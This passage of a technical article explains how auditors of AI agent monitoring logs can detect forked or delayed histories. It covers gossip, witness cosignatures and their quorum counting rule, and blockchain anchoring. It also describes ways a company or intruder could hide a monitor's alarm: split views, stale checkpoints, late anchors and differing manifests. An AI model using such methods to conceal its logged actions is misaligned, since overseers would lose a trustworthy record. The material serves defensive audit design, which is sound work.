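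The design assumes that at most f monitors are dishonest, out of at least 2f + 1, and that the honest ones can still reach each other if the dishonest ones pass nothing on. A joint signature requires f + 1 shares, so at least one comes from an honest monitor. The design also assumes a known limit on message delays and on how far the monitors' clocks disagree. With 32 monitors and f = 8, for example, nine shares are enough for a signature. If an attacker could delay messages between two groups of nine honest monitors beyond the assumed limit, each group might sign a different branch.

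CTng also handles a log operator that stays silent, which leaves a lone auditor with no signed proof. If the operator misses its deadline, each monitor signs an accusation, and f + 1 of these combine into a joint accusation that browsers accept. The joint accusation is testimony rather than mathematical proof, but at least one of the accusers must be honest.

Kong and colleagues tested a prototype with eight logs, 32 monitors and 400,000 new certificates an hour, slightly above the real worldwide rate in late 2024. The monitors agreed in 32.77 seconds when the system was set to tolerate three dishonest monitors. Tolerating eight took 67.11 seconds, or 34.51 seconds if the logs split their data into redundant pieces and sent each monitor only one piece. At three times the load, agreement took 77.04 seconds. A browser would download 249 KB a day, including information on revoked certificates.

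The tests ran on virtual machines with made-up data, and the published security argument is not yet a complete formal proof. Real networks would probably be slower. But the time grew in proportion to the volume of certificates, so AI auditors that exchanged only checkpoints should need far less time.

### Whom the evidence can blame

Detecting a fork is only part of the job if the auditors also want to know who did what. Treitz and Künnemann studied this with Tamarin, a program that searches automatically for proofs about security protocols. In their model, the attacker controls the network and can read, block, alter or replay messages, but cannot break a hash or forge a signature. The attacker may also control certificate authorities, log operators and certificate monitors, except those that a theorem explicitly trusts. Tamarin considers every possible run of the protocol, with any number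 of participants. It then proves that a property holds in all of them or finds a run in which it fails. (It does not always finish, and six of the proofs needed some manual help.)

They cared most about accountability. A protocol is accountable if its tests identify every party whose misconduct caused a violation and never identify an innocent one.

In a model of gossip analysed with the Tamarin prover, browsers report their checkpoints to a certificate monitor that everyone trusts. The log operator can still split the log by proving to a browser that a certificate is in it, then showing the monitor a version without that certificate. But the monitor has the browser's checkpoint and asks for a proof that the current log extends it, which the operator cannot give. Tamarin proved that this test identifies the dishonest log operator and never blames an honest one. The proof assumes that the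 browser checked its certificate against the checkpoint before reporting the checkpoint, and that enough browsers take part.

The same test cannot show whether the certificate authority also cheated. A checkpoint contains a root hash and no certificates, so the monitor knows that something is missing but not what. The missing certificate could be a forgery by a corrupt authority or a legitimate certificate that the log operator hid.

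AI auditors would face the same limit, because they need the entries from both branches to find out what the agent, its monitor and the reviewer did.

In their model, Treitz and Künnemann gave browsers and monitors a private, authenticated connection to the log, because an attacker on the network could otherwise replay an honest log's old reply and make its operator look guilty. An auditor who receives a company's checkpoint from a stranger should be similarly careful with any evidence other than two signed checkpoints that directly contradict each other.

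### Checking individual entries instead

Instead of comparing checkpoints, browsers can submit the certificates themselves to a trusted monitor, which checks whether each one is genuine and in the log. Chrome does this for a random sample from users who have opted in. A proof in Tamarin shows that, for every certificate the monitor checks, a dishonest authority can be identified even if the log operator is also dishonest, and a separate test identifies the operator. Submitting certificates reduces users' privacy because a list of certificates is a partial browsing history.

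Detection also depends on chance. Suppose browsers submit each certificate with probability p, and an attacker uses n forged ones. All the forgeries escape with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If browsers submit 1% of certificates, that chance is 1% for one forgery, 63% for 100, and 95% for 300.

Sharing a random sample of entries works well against mass attacks but badly against attacks that change only a few entries, and whoever forks a monitoring log is likely to change only a few. In the example with the regulator and the customer, the branches differ in three entries. If auditor B sent a random 1% of all entries to auditor A, the chance of including at least one of the three would be 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. To reach 95%, B would have to send 63% of the log. Comparing roots for the same log size always exposes the fork, however few entries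 differ. It seems sensible for auditors to compare roots routinely and share entries only if the roots disagree.

### Auditors who can simply call each other

Gossip was hard to set up between browsers because there are billions of them, with no existing relationships to build on. AI auditors are few and can easily identify and contact each other, so they can exchange keys in person and email each other checkpoints, which are only a few hundred bytes. Gossip between auditors also doesn't risk exposing anyone's browsing history, as it could between browsers.

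Not every pair of auditors has to compare checkpoints directly. Ten auditors form 45 pairs, but if all of them are honest and send their checkpoints to one shared mailbox, any fork between them will show up there. Google.com served much the same purpose in the simulation by Chuat and colleagues. If an auditor might be working with the company, no one should rely on it to pass checkpoints along, which is why CTng requires more than one route between its monitors.

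A strict non-disclosure agreement could stop auditors from comparing checkpoints if it covers everything the company hands over. There is little reason to restrict checkpoints. The log size in a checkpoint reveals how busy the agents are, but another auditor of the same log already knows that, so the agreement could exempt checkpoints.

Comparing checkpoints is harder for a regulator that can't reveal it is investigating the company, but it can still receive checkpoints without sending any. If customers and evaluators routinely send theirs to the regulator, it can compare them with its own and say nothing until it finds a conflict. This resembles the third route in *Gossiping in CT*, with the regulator as the trusted auditor. Customers benefit less from this arrangement, since they may learn of a fork only when the regulator acts.

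The company may also find out which auditors talk to each other. Suppose it has five auditors and wants to deceive one of them. If each of the other four independently has a 30% chance of being in touch with the victim, the same formula gives a 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, chance that a comparison exposes the fork. If the company knows that the victim is in touch with none of them, there is no such risk. If it knows that two auditors always compare notes, it can show both the same branch.

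For this reason, the secrecy that Dahlberg and colleagues wanted for network equipment would also be useful to AI auditors. Each contract could give the auditor a right to exchange checkpoints without having to disclose whether it does. The auditors also have to avoid revealing the exchange through their requests. If auditor B asks the company for a proof starting from the exact size of auditor A's last checkpoint, the company can guess that B got the number from A.

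### Three auditors in different months

Audits at different times cause another problem. Suppose auditor A visits at the end of March, B at the end of June and C at the end of September. The company's agents produce two million records a day, so the log has roughly 180 million entries at the first visit, 360 million at the second and 540 million at the third. In February, a monitor raised an alarm. The company shows the alarm to A and C but shows B a branch without it.

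If each auditor keeps only the checkpoint from its own visit, the auditors can't tell by meeting in October whether the company showed them forked histories. The three checkpoints have different sizes, so the auditors need consistency proofs from the company. The company can supply one for A and C, who are on the same branch, and claim that a damaged archive prevents it from supplying one for B. Nordberg and colleagues have auditors prove each old checkpoint consistent with the newest one before the old one expires, but that assumes a log that answers requests from anyone.

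The auditors can avoid this by having the company sign a checkpoint at the end of every month and give each auditor the full series to date, with a consistency proof between each month and the next.

| Auditor | Visit | Receives checkpoints for | Must keep for later comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | end of March | January to March | March |
| B | end of June | January to June | March and June |
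| C | end of September | January to September | March, June and September |

A and B can now compare their March checkpoints, and B and C can compare their June ones, without asking the company for anything. Since every auditor gets the same series, the company can't tell from the request which other audits B knows about. The whole series for C, with its proofs, is less than 12 kilobytes.

The company has no good way to answer B in June. If it gives B the same March checkpoint it gave A, that checkpoint covers the February alarm, and the company cannot prove that B's later checkpoints extend it. If it signs a different March checkpoint that fits B's branch, the proofs all work, but A and B then hold contradictory signed checkpoints for the same log and size. B therefore has to check the proofs during the visit and refuse to close the audit if one is missing.

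If B kept only its newest checkpoint, as the browsers in the simulation by Chuat and colleagues did, it would lose March, the only month it can compare directly with A. C also needs its March checkpoint, because without it C could compare checkpoints with A only through B, who might be unreachable or dishonest.

A and B should also compare in June rather than wait for October. If the company keeps entries only for the six-month legal minimum, it may delete February's entries from August. A comparison in October would still prove the fork, but the entries that could show what happened in February might be gone.

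The visit dates limit which entries each auditor can help check. A's March checkpoint doesn't cover an alarm in May, so only B and C can compare their records of it. Entries from July onwards appear only in C's checkpoints, so nobody can compare them until another auditor visits. Until B visits in June, no outsider has a checkpoint for anything after March, so the company could rewrite April and May for everyone and no later comparison would reveal it. If the company had to send each checkpoint to all three auditors on the day it was due, whether or not they were visiting, it would have at most a month to rewrite entries this way.

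## Theory: how witness signatures prevent a fork, and how many are needed

The three auditors in the last example had to keep old checkpoints for months and then find each other. Witnesses can spare them this work. A witness is an outside party that remembers the last checkpoint it signed for a log and signs a new checkpoint only if the new one extends the last. The operator collects these signatures, called cosignatures, before it shows a checkpoint to an auditor, and the auditor rejects any checkpoint with too few. Two auditors who never talk can be sure they are on the same branch if at least one honest witness signed both of their checkpoints.

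### Collective signing

In *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) proposed that certificate authorities, log operators and similar bodies send every statement to a large and varied group of witnesses to cosign before publishing it. Their main worry was that an attacker who stole an authority's key could sign a false statement and show it to only one victim. If the victim's software requires cosignatures, the attacker must also steal the witnesses' keys or show the false statement to honest witnesses. The software can check cosignatures without contacting anyone, so this defence, unlike gossip, works even if the attacker controls the victim's whole internet connection.

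Thousands of separate signatures would take too long to collect and check, so their protocol, CoSi, combines them into one. It uses Schnorr signatures, which rely on a kind of arithmetic where anyone can calculate G^x from a number x, but nobody knows a practical way to get from G^x back to x. Each witness keeps a secret number x and publishes G^x as its public key. A round has four steps:

1. The operator announces that it wants a signature.
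2. Each witness picks a new random number v and sends back G^v. The product of all these values is V.
3. The operator hashes V together with the checkpoint, which gives a number c, and sends c and the checkpoint to the witnesses.
4. Each witness that accepts the checkpoint returns v − cx. The sum of these replies is s.

The pair (c, s) is the collective signature. To check it, an auditor multiplies the witnesses' public keys to get X and calculates G^s · X^c. The parts that contain the secret numbers cancel out and leave V. The auditor then hashes V with the checkpoint and sees whether the result is c. If some witnesses were absent, the signature lists them and the auditor leaves their keys out of X. (Each witness must prove in advance that it knows its own secret number. Otherwise a dishonest witness could construct a public key that lets it sign on another witness's behalf.)

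The messages travel through a tree of witnesses, each of which combines the replies from below and passes the result up. Syta and colleagues tested this on up to 32 computers, with an artificial round-trip delay of 200 milliseconds between any two witnesses. With 8,192 simulated witnesses, a round took slightly over two seconds on average and always less than three. The largest run had 33,825 witnesses, more than a thousand per computer. Collecting separate signatures was faster in small groups but became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. Adding CoSi to an existing Certificate Transparency server took 315 lines of code and less than a week of one person's time.

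A monitoring log is more likely to have ten witnesses than ten thousand, so its operator can collect a separate signature from each. As in CoSi, the witnesses would still sign a checkpoint before auditors accept it.

### What a witness checks before it signs

*Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification from the open project C2SP, describes how an operator gets a cosignature from one witness. The witness has a list of logs with their public keys, and for each log it has to store only the latest checkpoint it verified.

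Take the seven-entry log again. The witness has already cosigned the four-entry checkpoint with root L, and the company now wants a cosignature for branch A, which contains the alarm. It sends the old size (4), the consistency proof (here the single hash R-A), and the new signed checkpoint. The witness then does the following:

1. It looks up the log's name and checks the company's signature.
2. It checks that the old size in the request is the size it has stored.
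3. It uses the proof to check that the new root extends its stored root.
4. It replaces the stored checkpoint with the new one.
5. It signs the new checkpoint together with the current time and returns the cosignature.

Now the company tries to get a cosignature for branch B. It sends an old size of 4, the hash R-B and branch B's seven-entry checkpoint. The proof is valid, but the witness has stored a size of 7, so it refuses and replies with that number. The company can try again with an old size of 7, but the witness compares the two seven-entry roots, finds that they differ, and refuses again. Waiting until branch B has nine entries doesn't help, because the company would have to prove that those nine begin with the seven from branch A.

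The failed attempts can leave evidence, since each request contains a checkpoint signed by the company. The specification allows a witness to keep such a request as possible proof of misbehaviour but does not require it to. Auditors would benefit from requiring this in their agreements with witnesses, because branch B's seven-entry checkpoint contradicts the one the witness has already signed.

The witness receives only hashes, sizes, names and signatures, and never sees a log entry.

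### Checking and saving in one step

The specification requires a witness to save the new checkpoint before it sends its cosignature. Otherwise, a witness that crashed after sending but before saving would restart with the four-entry checkpoint in storage, even though the company already had its signature on branch A. It would then sign branch B as well.

It also requires the witness to check and save each checkpoint in a single step that no other request can interrupt. Otherwise, even requests for an unforked log can cause trouble. Suppose two requests arrive together, both starting from four entries, one for seven entries and the other for nine. The witness checks each against its stored four-entry checkpoint, and both pass. It saves and signs the nine-entry checkpoint, then saves and signs the seven-entry one.

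The witness no longer has a record of entries 8 and 9. The company can write two different entries in their place, prove that the new log extends the first seven, and get a cosignature on a second nine-entry checkpoint that contradicts the first. A company that knew about the flaw could get conflicting cosignatures more directly by sending the witness both branches of a fork at the same time.

It is worse if a witness loses all its stored checkpoints. When a witness has no record of cosigning a log, the protocol has it accept an old size of zero and an empty proof. A witness that loses its data in a disk failure will therefore sign whichever branch it receives first. If it restores a backup, it will accept any branch that extends the checkpoint in the backup.

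The company can easily find out which witnesses have lost their stored state, because an operator that has lost track of a witness's state is allowed to send it a request with an old size of zero. The witness replies with the size it has stored, or signs if it has none.

A witness that has lost its record of what it has signed poses as great a risk of a fork as a dishonest one. It seems safest for such a witness to retire its key and return with a new one, so that auditors can decide whether to accept the new key.

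### What a cosignature claims

*Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a companion specification, defines what a witness states by signing. In the older of its two formats, the witness states that the largest consistent checkpoint it has observed for the log at the given time has the given root hash. In the newer format, which resists attacks by quantum computers, the witness states that the tree is consistent with every other view of the log it has observed. If the signature includes a time, as the witness protocol requires, the witness also states that it has observed no larger consistent tree.

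Each of these statements describes what one witness has observed. Rasmus Dahlberg wrote in 2022 on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency log project, that a cosignature means only that nobody has presented a split view to that witness, and that one could still exist. The first time a witness signs for a log, it has no earlier version to compare against.

Niels Möller, another contributor to the list, suggested reading a timestamped cosignature as three claims: the witness has seen the log publish this tree; at the stated time, this was the latest tree the witness had seen the log publish; and the tree includes every entry from this log that the witness has ever cosigned. Möller found it confusing to say that the witness attests that the log is append-only, because it can attest only to the trees it has cosigned.

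If auditor B receives branch B with a cosignature from an honest witness, the auditor knows that this witness has not signed branch A, but not whether another witness has. The cosignature also doesn't show whether the monitor's score was 0.06, because the witness never saw the score.

### How many signatures prevent a fork

Suppose all auditors use the same list of n witnesses and require k cosignatures on every checkpoint. Auditor A's and auditor B's checkpoints each have k signatures. Those 2k signatures come from only n witnesses, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both.

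An honest witness never signs two checkpoints that contradict each other. Let b be the number of dishonest witnesses. If more than b witnesses signed both checkpoints, at least one of them is honest, so the checkpoints cannot contradict each other. The operator therefore cannot fork the log if 2k − n is greater than b, or in other words if

2k > n + b.

A fork is always possible if 2k is no greater than n + b. The b dishonest witnesses sign both branches, and the operator divides the honest ones between them. Each branch still needs k − b honest signatures, and the n − b honest witnesses are enough to supply both.

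If auditors require signatures from three of five witnesses, a fork can succeed even when only witness 5 is working with the company and the other four follow the protocol. Witnesses 1, 2 and 5 can sign the branch with the alarm, while witnesses 3, 4 and 5 sign the branch without it.

If the auditors require four signatures, each branch needs three honest witnesses in addition to witness 5. The two branches together need six honest witnesses, and there are only four. Requiring five signatures out of seven also prevents a fork when two witnesses are dishonest. Each branch again needs three honest signatures, six in total, and there are only five honest witnesses.

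The rule predates transparency logs. In *Byzantine quorum systems*, Malkhi and Reiter (1998) studied data stored on n servers, f of which may behave arbitrarily. For signed data, they gave a safe group size of (n + f + 1)/2, rounded up, which is the same condition solved for k.

Syta and colleagues mention forks of this kind in a footnote, where they require 2f + 1 signatures from at least 3f + 1 witnesses. In their main threat model, at most f witnesses are dishonest and a client demands only f + 1 signatures, so at least one honest witness has seen the statement and a thief can't keep it secret. This doesn't prevent a fork, because a different honest witness may have seen each branch. Someone would still have to compare what the two witnesses signed, which is one reason Syta and colleagues want witnesses to publish it.

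In CTng, nine signatures from 32 monitors are enough to prevent a fork when eight monitors are dishonest, but only because the monitors compare checkpoints before they sign. Witnesses that never contact each other would need 21 signatures, but their protection against forks wouldn't depend on how quickly messages arrive.

The number of signatures auditors require matters much more than whether the number of witnesses is odd. Requiring signatures from three out of four witnesses prevents a fork even if one witness is dishonest, but requiring three out of five does not. Popular accounts are vaguer about the number. For example, transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* describes using a set of witnesses, "ideally an odd number", to detect split views.

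Overlapping signatures also help auditors who visit at different times. Suppose auditor A accepts a checkpoint in March and auditor B accepts a larger one in June. The honest witness who signed both has checked, step by step, that the June log extends the March log. The auditors therefore don't need to compare checkpoints of the same size or get a new proof from the company, provided that the witness kept its record of what it had signed and the list of witnesses stayed the same.

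### Witnesses that refuse or go offline

The more signatures the auditors require, the fewer witnesses it takes to stop the log. If they require all five, a single witness can prevent the company from producing an acceptable checkpoint, whether out of malice or because its server is down. The numbers follow directly from the rule:

| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses that still cannot cause a fork | Witnesses that can be missing |
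|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 of 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 of 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 of 15 | 0 | 7 |
| 11 of 15 | 6 | 4 |

A dishonest witness can sign conflicting histories or refuse to sign. If b of the n witnesses may do either, the auditors can require at most n − b signatures, or those witnesses could block the log by refusing. They must also require more than (n + b)/2 signatures to prevent a fork. Both conditions can hold only if n is greater than 3b, so it takes at least four witnesses to cope with one dishonest one, seven to cope with two, and ten to cope with three.

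If c honest witnesses may be offline while b others are dishonest, n must be greater than 3b + 2c. With one offline and one dishonest, that means six witnesses and four required signatures.

In another message to the Sigsum list, in 2023, Möller looked for the smallest k at which any k honest witnesses are enough both to keep the log running and to prevent a fork. The answer is two thirds of n, rounded down, plus one. That gives 3 of 4, 4 of 5, 5 of 7 and 7 of 10. With a lower requirement, such as 5 of 8, even six honest witnesses don't prevent a fork, because the two dishonest ones can sign both branches alongside three honest ones on each. Möller also noted that a group needs at least four witnesses before it has any redundancy. (Two out of three can survive an outage, but only if none of the witnesses is dishonest.)

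Projects sometimes knowingly accept a lower number. In January 2025, Dahlberg suggested requiring cosignatures from 8 of 15 witnesses for one of Sigsum's logs. Möller replied that a dishonest log and one compromised witness could then create a fork, with seven honest witnesses on each side. He still thought 8 was a reasonable starting point, because the witnesses were similar devices and the easiest way to compromise one was probably through its software updates, which could compromise all 15 just as easily.

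Counting machines can therefore overstate the protection they give. Malkhi and Reiter's general rule replaces f with a list of the groups of servers that might fail together, such as those with the same administrator or software. The servers shared by any two quorums must not all belong to one such group. If a single bad update could take over all 15 witnesses, they all belong to one group, and even requiring all 15 signatures would not prevent a fork.

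A failed fork can also leave a log permanently stuck. Suppose the auditors require four of five signatures, and the company gets three witnesses to sign branch A and two to sign branch B. Neither branch can reach four, because an honest witness that has signed one branch won't sign the other. A participant in *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)*, a discussion of a proposed new form of website certificate, describes a similar situation in which each mirror (a server that keeps a copy of the log) stays locked to the view it received, and people would have to repair the damage.

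The same thing can happen to an honest company that restores an old backup after some witnesses have signed a newer checkpoint. The company should therefore store new entries in more than one place before asking the first witness to sign.

### Auditors with different witness lists

So far, every auditor has used the same list of witnesses. If instead auditor A trusts only witness 1 and auditor B trusts only witness 2, the company can send branch A to witness 1 and branch B to witness 2. Both witnesses are honest, and both sign because neither has seen a conflicting version. Each auditor receives every signature it asked for, so the fork succeeds.

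Letting each auditor choose which witnesses to check is therefore not enough to prevent a fork. Syta and colleagues have clients look for cosignatures from "an appropriate subset of the witnesses" and let each client decide what is appropriate, for example 50%. That may be enough to expose a false statement to honest witnesses. But if there are ten witnesses and an auditor requires only five cosignatures, the operator can fork the log by showing a different version to each half, even if every witness is honest.

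The counting rule extends easily to different lists. Let auditor A require j signatures and auditor B require k, and let u be the number of different witnesses on the two lists together. At least j + k − u witnesses must have signed both checkpoints, so a fork is impossible if

j + k > u + b.

Here is what happens if each auditor has a list of five witnesses and requires four signatures:

| Witnesses on both lists | Different witnesses in total | Result |
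|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | No fork with up to two dishonest witnesses |
| 4 | 6 | No fork with up to one dishonest witness |
| 3 | 7 | No fork if every witness is honest |
| 2 | 8 | Fork possible even if every witness is honest |

In the last row, A's list might contain witnesses 1 to 5 and B's list witnesses 4 to 8. Witnesses 1 to 4 sign for A, and witnesses 5 to 8 sign for B. Each auditor then has signatures from four of its five witnesses, and no witness has signed twice.

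*Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (Cachin and Tackmann, 2019) develops a more general condition for parties who disagree about whom to trust. Each party names the groups that it thinks could fail together. For any set of signers that would satisfy party A and any set that would satisfy party B, the signers common to both sets must not all belong to a group that both parties think could fail together.

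Even specialists have misjudged how much overlap is needed. Cachin and Tackmann describe the case of Ripple, a blockchain network whose members each choose a list of other members to trust. Early literature suggested that any two lists should overlap by at least 20%. A later analysis raised the figure to more than 40%, and another to at least 90%. These percentages don't apply directly to witnesses, because Ripple's members have to agree on new transactions, which is harder than witnessing a log. Under the counting rule, two lists of ten witnesses must share at least seven if eight signatures are required and up to two witnesses are dishonest.

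An auditor can't prevent a fork just by choosing its own witnesses carefully. If auditor A is right about which witnesses are honest and auditor B is wrong, the company can still deceive B, and A will not notice. *Symmetry all the way down* (2026) analyses such mixed cases, where some parties foresaw the failures that happened and others didn't. Mixed cases can't arise when all parties share one set of assumptions, because those assumptions are then right or wrong for everyone.

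The simplest remedy is for all auditors of a log to use the same list of witnesses and the same minimum number of signatures, perhaps published by a regulator. In the Sigsum discussion, Dahlberg argued for a similar simplification across logs, because a separate quorum for each log would make split views much harder to analyse. An auditor who trusts some other witness can also require its signature, but should not count it toward the shared minimum.

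In CoSi, the authority publishes the list of witnesses. That would be unwise for a monitoring log, since the company could fill the list with friendly firms or machines it secretly controls. Letting anyone join would also be unsafe, as Syta and colleagues warn, because an attacker could enrol enough fake witnesses to reach the threshold.

Changing the witness list between audits creates the same problem. Suppose a regulator replaces two of the five witnesses after A's audit in March and before B's in June. The auditors then have only three witnesses in common, and a fork is possible if one of those three is dishonest. A new witness can reduce the risk by starting from a checkpoint that the old quorum signed, instead of signing the first checkpoint it receives.

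Auditors may have good reason to require different numbers of signatures from the same list of witnesses. Suppose there are five witnesses, and customers require three signatures while the regulator requires all five. Because 3 + 5 is greater than 5 + 2, the company can't put the regulator and a customer on different branches, even with the help of two witnesses.

The company could still show two customers different histories with the help of one witness. But the honest witnesses would be on different branches, and the company could never again get all five signatures on a checkpoint for the regulator. If the regulator requires regular checkpoints, it will notice that something is wrong, though it might at first mistake the fork for an outage.

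*Transparency Log Witness Protocol* includes an unfinished note that parties reading the whole log may need more cosignatures than ordinary users do. C2SP has not yet settled how they should get them. Dahlberg similarly said that the 8-of-15 proposal was meant for people verifying a single entry, not for those who watch the log.

### Old checkpoints with valid signatures

The day after the alarm, the company could still give auditor B the genuine four-entry checkpoint, with four genuine cosignatures. Design notes from Sigsum (2021) call this a slow-down attack. The witnesses might have cosigned six checkpoints, but the operator passes on only the first three, or releases a new one only occasionally.

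The time in each cosignature limits how long this can go on. A witness that has signed the seven-entry checkpoint will not sign the four-entry one again with a new time, because the size it has stored may never go down. Auditor B can therefore refuse any checkpoint unless all four required cosignatures are less than, say, 24 hours old.

Suppose auditor A has a seven-entry checkpoint whose last cosignature dates from noon on Monday. If the number of signatures satisfies the counting rule, at least one honest witness has signed both A's checkpoint and the four-entry checkpoint that the company wants to give B. That witness must have signed the smaller checkpoint first, so before noon on Monday. By noon on Tuesday at the latest, that signature will be too old for B to accept, so the company can keep B at most 24 hours behind A.

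This works even if the dishonest witnesses lie about the time, because it depends only on the honest witness that signed both. That witness's clock must be right, and B must check the age of every signature it counts. If B checked only the newest, one dishonest witness could make an old checkpoint appear current.

In the Sigsum notes, one participant objected that out-of-date views were a separate problem from forks and that solving it would make witnesses more complicated. He preferred to have the parties that check a log actively collect checkpoints from many sources. Another replied that this would force those parties to gossip again, which witnesses were supposed to make unnecessary. According to the notes, it is also impossible to prove afterwards when a signature was made. Someone who forgot to sign a document dated 20 August can sign it two weeks later and still date the signature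 20 August.

Timestamps also don't force the company to add anything to the log. If nothing has happened, the company can ask the witnesses to sign the same checkpoint again with a new time. The protocol allows this so that an inactive log doesn't appear out of date, but a company that wants to delay recording an alarm can do the same. Every auditor then sees the same four entries with fresh signatures, and the witnesses can't tell whether the agent is idle or the company has stopped recording events.

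## Controlled experiments: AI agent logs under deliberate tampering

The counting rule for witnesses guarantees a result only if the software follows it. In 2026 several developers built tamper-evident logs for AI agents, and some attacked their own logs to see what a verifier would catch. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) included forks among the attacks. They built five versions of a logger, each adding a layer to the previous one, and tampered with the output of all five.

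### Five loggers and four attacks

A program simulated the agent by generating 10,000 events in eight categories, such as file edits, shell commands, approvals and delegation to other agents. About 15% of the events ran at the same time as others.

Every version except the simplest stores an event in eight parts: the action the model proposed, the policy checks on it, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had read, the versions of the code, and the agent that delegated the task. A monitor's verdict would fit among the policy checks.

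| Version | What it adds | Edits caught | Deletions caught | Reorderings caught | Forks caught | Median time per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Plain text records | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.3 µs |
| Schema | The eight-part format | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 µs |
| Chain | The previous record's hash in each record | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 48.2 µs |
| Merkle | A hash tree over every 100 events | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 48.8 µs |
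| Full | Publication of each tree's root on a blockchain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.6 µs |

Bindschaedler and colleagues made each attack at ten positions, eight spread evenly through the log and two at the very end. No version raised a false alarm.

The hash chain's 90% detection rate comes from catching edits at nine of the ten positions tested. It missed only the edit to the final event, because no later record contains that event's hash. The percentage therefore depends on which positions the experimenters chose. If they had edited each of the 10,000 events in turn, the chain would have caught 9,999 of the edits.

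The single miss also shows that the simulated attacker was crude, since it left the later records unchanged. An attacker that recalculated their hashes would have escaped detection at all ten positions. The tree catches the edit to the final event because the verifier compares each event with a leaf hash stored when the tree was complete, but an attacker who could also replace the stored hashes would evade this check too. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that their detection rates hold only for the evidence they assumed the verifier had.

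### How anchoring works

Anchoring means publishing a log's root hash in a place where everyone sees the same value. Here that place is a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers store and keep in one agreed order. Bindschaedler and colleagues call each batch of 100 events an epoch. When an epoch is full, the recorder does the following:

1. It builds a hash tree over the 100 events, with root M.
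2. It hashes M together with the previous epoch's root to get the new epoch root, R.
3. It sends R and a hash of the previous epoch root to a smart contract, which is a small program that runs on the blockchain.
4. The contract stores both values with the epoch number, the sender's address and the time.

To check an event, an auditor calculates the epoch root from the event and its inclusion proof, and compares the result with the root on the blockchain. The auditor also checks that each anchor points back to the one before it, which would expose a missing epoch.

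The recorder stores event content off the blockchain and encrypts each event with a separate key, so the operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand. Two auditors with keys to different events can still each confirm that their events belong to the anchored log.

Suppose the alarm from the two-auditor example falls in epoch 12, and the company anchors the root of branch A. Auditor B receives branch B, calculates a different root, and rejects the branch. The two auditors don't need to contact each other, because both compare what they received with the same public value.

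The company might then anchor the root of branch B as well. If two anchors from one identity have the same epoch number, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour. The blockchain fixes the order of the anchors, so any two auditors who apply this rule will agree on which root counts. To apply it, they have to search for an earlier anchor and not stop at the first root that matches.

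The rule establishes which root was published first, but this doesn't prove that the history behind it is true. An intruder who steals an honest company's anchoring key could publish a false root for epoch 13 before the real epoch 13 is full. The company's genuine root would then arrive second and look like the misbehaviour.

(The design of the tree also leaves a small gap. If the number of events isn't a power of two, the recorder fills the tree by repeating the last event, so an epoch with events a, b and c has the same root as one with a, b, c and c. The anchored root fits both. A verifier would have to notice that the last two records have the same sequence number.)

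### Ways around an anchor

An auditor has to know which contract and sender address belong to the operator. In this design, the operator publishes them outside the blockchain, for example in a signed manifest. An operator could send two auditors different manifests, then anchor branch A from one address and branch B from another. Each auditor would find that their branch matched its anchor, and the rule about conflicting anchors would not apply because the anchors came from different addresses.

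Anchoring therefore still requires auditors to agree, but only on one short document that rarely changes. They could compare manifests once, at the start, or get the address from a regulator.

Events are also unprotected until their epoch is anchored. At one event per second, an epoch of 100 events leaves up to 100 seconds of history without a public root, and an epoch of 1,000 events leaves about 17 minutes. A company with two million records a day would fill a 100-event epoch in about four seconds, but would have to pay for 20,000 anchors a day. The auditor should also wait until the blockchain can no longer drop or reorder the anchor's transaction.

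The company can lengthen this gap by anchoring late, which gives it more time to choose a history. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that someone outside the company should check that anchors arrive regularly. This watcher doesn't have to be trusted to store roots, but needing one weakens an advantage they claim for a blockchain, which is that it works without an honest watcher.

### What the fork test can show

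For the fork test, Bindschaedler and colleagues recorded one branch and anchored its roots. They then recorded a second branch with a separate recorder and compared its epoch roots with those published for the first. At all ten fork positions, every forked epoch had a different root from the published one.

The 100% result was almost certain in advance, since nobody knows how to find two different sets of events with the same hash. The test is still useful because it confirms that the recorder and verifier calculate and compare the right values. But it only checks the program, and the 100% is not an estimate of how often anchoring would catch a dishonest company.

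The result comes from a single deterministic run. The ten forks were not a random sample of real attacks, and even if they had been, catching all ten would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate as high as 26%. The same procedure would presumably give the same result at any other position in the log, so more runs of it would add little. It is unknown how the system would cope with a different procedure, such as two manifests, a late anchor or a stolen key.

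The simulated attacker was also an intruder who takes over the agent's computer, not the company itself. The system guarantees protection only for the history from before the takeover. In the fork test, someone had already anchored the original branch honestly, whereas a company that plans to deceive its auditors decides what to anchor and when.

Detection rose from 0% to 100% because the verifier gained a record to compare with its own branch. In the Chain and Merkle versions, it had only one branch, so it could not have detected a fork. If someone had emailed it the original epoch roots, it would have caught all ten forks without a blockchain. The experiment therefore supports the theory's conclusion that an auditor needs a second root from a source the operator can't alter, but it doesn't show which source is best.

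Bindschaedler and colleagues say that fork detection is not a property of a single log, and that they ran no comparison with signed digests or timestamping services. They compare the alternatives only by argument. In their analysis, a public blockchain is the only option that doesn't require the parties to agree in advance on an intermediary. They assume that a transparency log requires everyone to trust its operator. Witnesses are meant to remove the need for that trust, but the comparison doesn't include a log with witnesses.

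They also concede that a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler where a company and its auditors have already agreed on one. Most audits of monitoring logs probably fit that description, since a regulator can name the witnesses it accepts and a customer can put them in the contract. The case for a blockchain is stronger when one company's agent causes damage at another and the two had no contract beforehand.

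In a separate test of such a dispute, all five versions held enough information to settle it, but only the anchored version counted as verifiable by a neutral third party. The second result follows from how the experimenters defined neutral verification, so it adds no evidence.

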